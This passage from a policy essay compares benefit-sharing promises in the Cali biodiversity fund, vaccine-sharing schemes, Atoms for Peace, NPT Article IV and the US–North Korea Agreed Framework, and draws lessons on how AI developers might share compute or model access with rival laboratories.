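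Companies hold back for several reasons. In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, the policy researcher Juliette Landry says a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Companies also want to know how recipients will use the money, and whether national governments will charge them again after they pay into the fund. El Espectador's *COP17* reported that Astrid Schomaker, the head of the biodiversity convention's secretariat, called the sums disappointing but said companies need time to trust a new fund.

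Governments did little to change this at their next summit, in Armenia in October 2026. They confirmed the suggested rates but postponed other rules, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. They will meet again in Quito in 2028, Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports.

Companies pay for biological information from all over the world under both WHO's influenza system and the Cali Fund, but WHO has more leverage. It deals with a few dozen manufacturers that need its laboratory network every year. The Cali Fund has nothing to withhold, because a company can download the data whether it pays or not. Asianet Newsable also notes that only 16 per cent of sequences in the main databases come with a country of origin.

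The fund's record shows that an open invitation to share profits attracts very few promises. The large companies never promised to pay, so they broke no promise, and the few companies that did promise seem to have kept their word. In October two firms had pledged a further $3,571, and by 10 November the fund's total had risen by $3,503. An appeal to AI developers might do somewhat better, because a handful of companies would earn most of the money and everyone could see which of them had refused, but each company could still ask Landry's question about its competitors.

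### Reactors in exchange for renouncing weapons

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share it for power, medicine and farming, a programme later called Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb four years earlier, so the United States could no longer keep the science to itself. Over the following decades, the United States and other countries supplied dozens of countries with reactors, fuel and training. Recipients promised to use them peacefully, but early inspections were often weak.

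India's 1974 nuclear test showed how much could depend on the wording of a promise. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India took plutonium from the reactor and in May 1974 set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada considered this a breach and ended its nuclear cooperation. India replied that it had promised only peaceful use, and that the test was peaceful. By then India had the plutonium and trained staff, and Canada could not take them back.

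The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange more explicit and required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. In Article IV, all parties recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article is legally binding but sets no amounts, dates or recipients. Developing countries have complained for decades that suppliers withhold technology, and suppliers have replied that they share as much as is prudent. Neither side can prove its case, and the vaguer AI pledges have the same problem.

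Researchers disagree about what this assistance did. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they also faced a military threat. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a similar pattern for assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also carries out the inspections. The pattern came from help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and handling it after use. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that states were more likely to acquire weapons after receiving sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

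These studies cannot entirely rule out that the desire for a bomb came first, since a government that wants one has good reason to ask for a reactor. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that between 1954 and 2000 countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also draw the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and give a country more to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions.

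The United States used that leverage as a supplier to South Korea. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, while secretly exploring a bomb. American officials threatened to withhold finance for its next power reactor and warned that the wider relationship was at risk, and South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976. The United States also had tens of thousands of troops defending the country, so the threat to reactor finance was probably only part of the reason.

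The evidence suggests that the kind of help a country receives matters more than whether it receives any. Power reactors that depend on foreign fuel give the supplier leverage over the recipient, while a plant for extracting plutonium lets the recipient do without the supplier. Reserved API capacity is more like the fuel, and training methods or model weights are more like the plant.

A country whose nuclear fuel supplier cuts it off can usually run its reactors for months on the fuel it has, which leaves time to negotiate, but an AI developer can end API access in seconds. This gives the developer more leverage than any fuel supplier had, and gives the recipient a stronger reason to refuse the bargain or build its own system in secret.

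### Eight years of the Agreed Framework

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea is perhaps the nearest precedent for a soft commitment to share benefits with a dangerous rival. North Korea had a small reactor that made plutonium and was building two larger ones. It agreed to freeze all three, along with its plant for extracting plutonium. The United States agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, it would arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations.

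The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea was not a treaty, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in 1996 that it was non-binding. The two governments relied instead on the order of the steps. North Korea would not receive key nuclear components until inspectors were satisfied about its past nuclear activities, and it did not have to dismantle its own reactors until the new ones it had been promised were complete.

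North Korea froze the plants within weeks, and inspectors stayed at the site for eight years. The oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The reactors fell much further behind. The first was due in 2003, but the international consortium building them didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002.

By then North Korea had been secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors that month, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

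Defenders of the agreement point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the two unfinished reactors would have produced about 275 kilograms a year. That is enough for about 34 bombs a year, at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. North Korea never finished either reactor. The United States contributed about $400 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics reply that North Korea took the oil and looked for another route that inspectors were not watching. Both sides are partly right, because the promise restrained only the work that inspectors could see.

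A rival AI laboratory would find a long freeze much harder to accept than North Korea did. North Korea restarted its small reactor about two months after expelling the inspectors, and the plutonium it made was as useful as it would have been in 1994. A laboratory that had stopped all research in 2018 and resumed in 2026 would have had to start again from the first GPT model. Because a freeze in AI quickly becomes permanent, the rival would need to receive benefits early and regularly. A developer can supply compute or model access from the first day of the freeze, which is not possible with a power reactor.

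### What the kept promises had in common

| Promise | How binding | What arrived | Effect on recipients' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP: about 11 per cent of pandemic vaccine production | Contracts | Untested | Most already shared viruses |
| COVAX purchases: up to 4.5 billion doses | Contracts | Under 240 million by September 2021 | Some sought their own supply |
| COVAX donations: 1.3 billion doses | Soft | 307 million by the end of November 2021 | The same |
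| Pandemic Agreement: 20 per cent of production | Treaty that no country can yet sign | Nothing due yet | None yet |
| Cali Fund: 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue | Voluntary | $10,588 | None |
| Article IV: exchange of civilian nuclear technology | Treaty without amounts | Reactors, fuel and training for many countries | Disputed |
| Agreed Framework: two reactors, and oil every year | Soft | Most of the oil, no reactors | Froze plutonium, enriched uranium in secret |

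How binding a promise was explains little about whether the goods arrived. COVAX's contracts did not get vaccine out of India, while North Korea received oil for eight years under a non-binding text. Seven well-known, dissimilar promises are too few to prove a rule. But where it is clear why a promise was kept or broken, the reasons were mostly timing, scarcity and what the recipient had to do in return.

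Promises of small, regular deliveries were kept more reliably than promises of large ones due at the end. North Korea got its oil every year but never got a reactor, and WHO has collected most of its yearly contributions. This must be partly because small promises are easier to keep. Regular deliveries also let the recipient notice early that something is wrong, whereas North Korea watched the reactors fall behind schedule for years but could not call any one month's delay a breach. This fits the theory of reassurance, in which trust grows through repeated steps.

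Scarcity broke promises that were probably sincere. India in 2021 and the United States in 2009 kept vaccine that others were counting on because their own people needed it. Fuel oil was never scarce enough in the United States to force that choice. AI compute is scarce now and is likely to be scarcest near the end of a race, when the developer that made the promise wants every chip. A developer can prepare for this by delivering a percentage of new capacity as it comes online, as influenza manufacturers have agreed to do with vaccine.

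The cases differ most in whether both sides had duties. WHO supplies viruses, so manufacturers have a reason to keep dealing with it. North Korea could restart its reactor, so the United States had a reason to keep sending oil. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard's threat to resume racing similarly keeps the leader sharing. COVAX's recipients and the communities that the Cali Fund is meant to help had nothing to withhold, and they waited longest. But duties on both sides also give each side an excuse to stop. By 2002 the United States could point to North Korea's secret uranium enrichment, North Korea could point to the undelivered reactors, and the arrangement collapsed within three months.

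A developer could limit that risk by matching each delivery to one visible act by the recipient. For example, it could supply three months of compute to a state laboratory that let inspectors examine its training records for the same three months. If either side failed to do its part, the other would lose three months of benefit and could offer to start again, rather than finding out after eight years that neither had got what it wanted.
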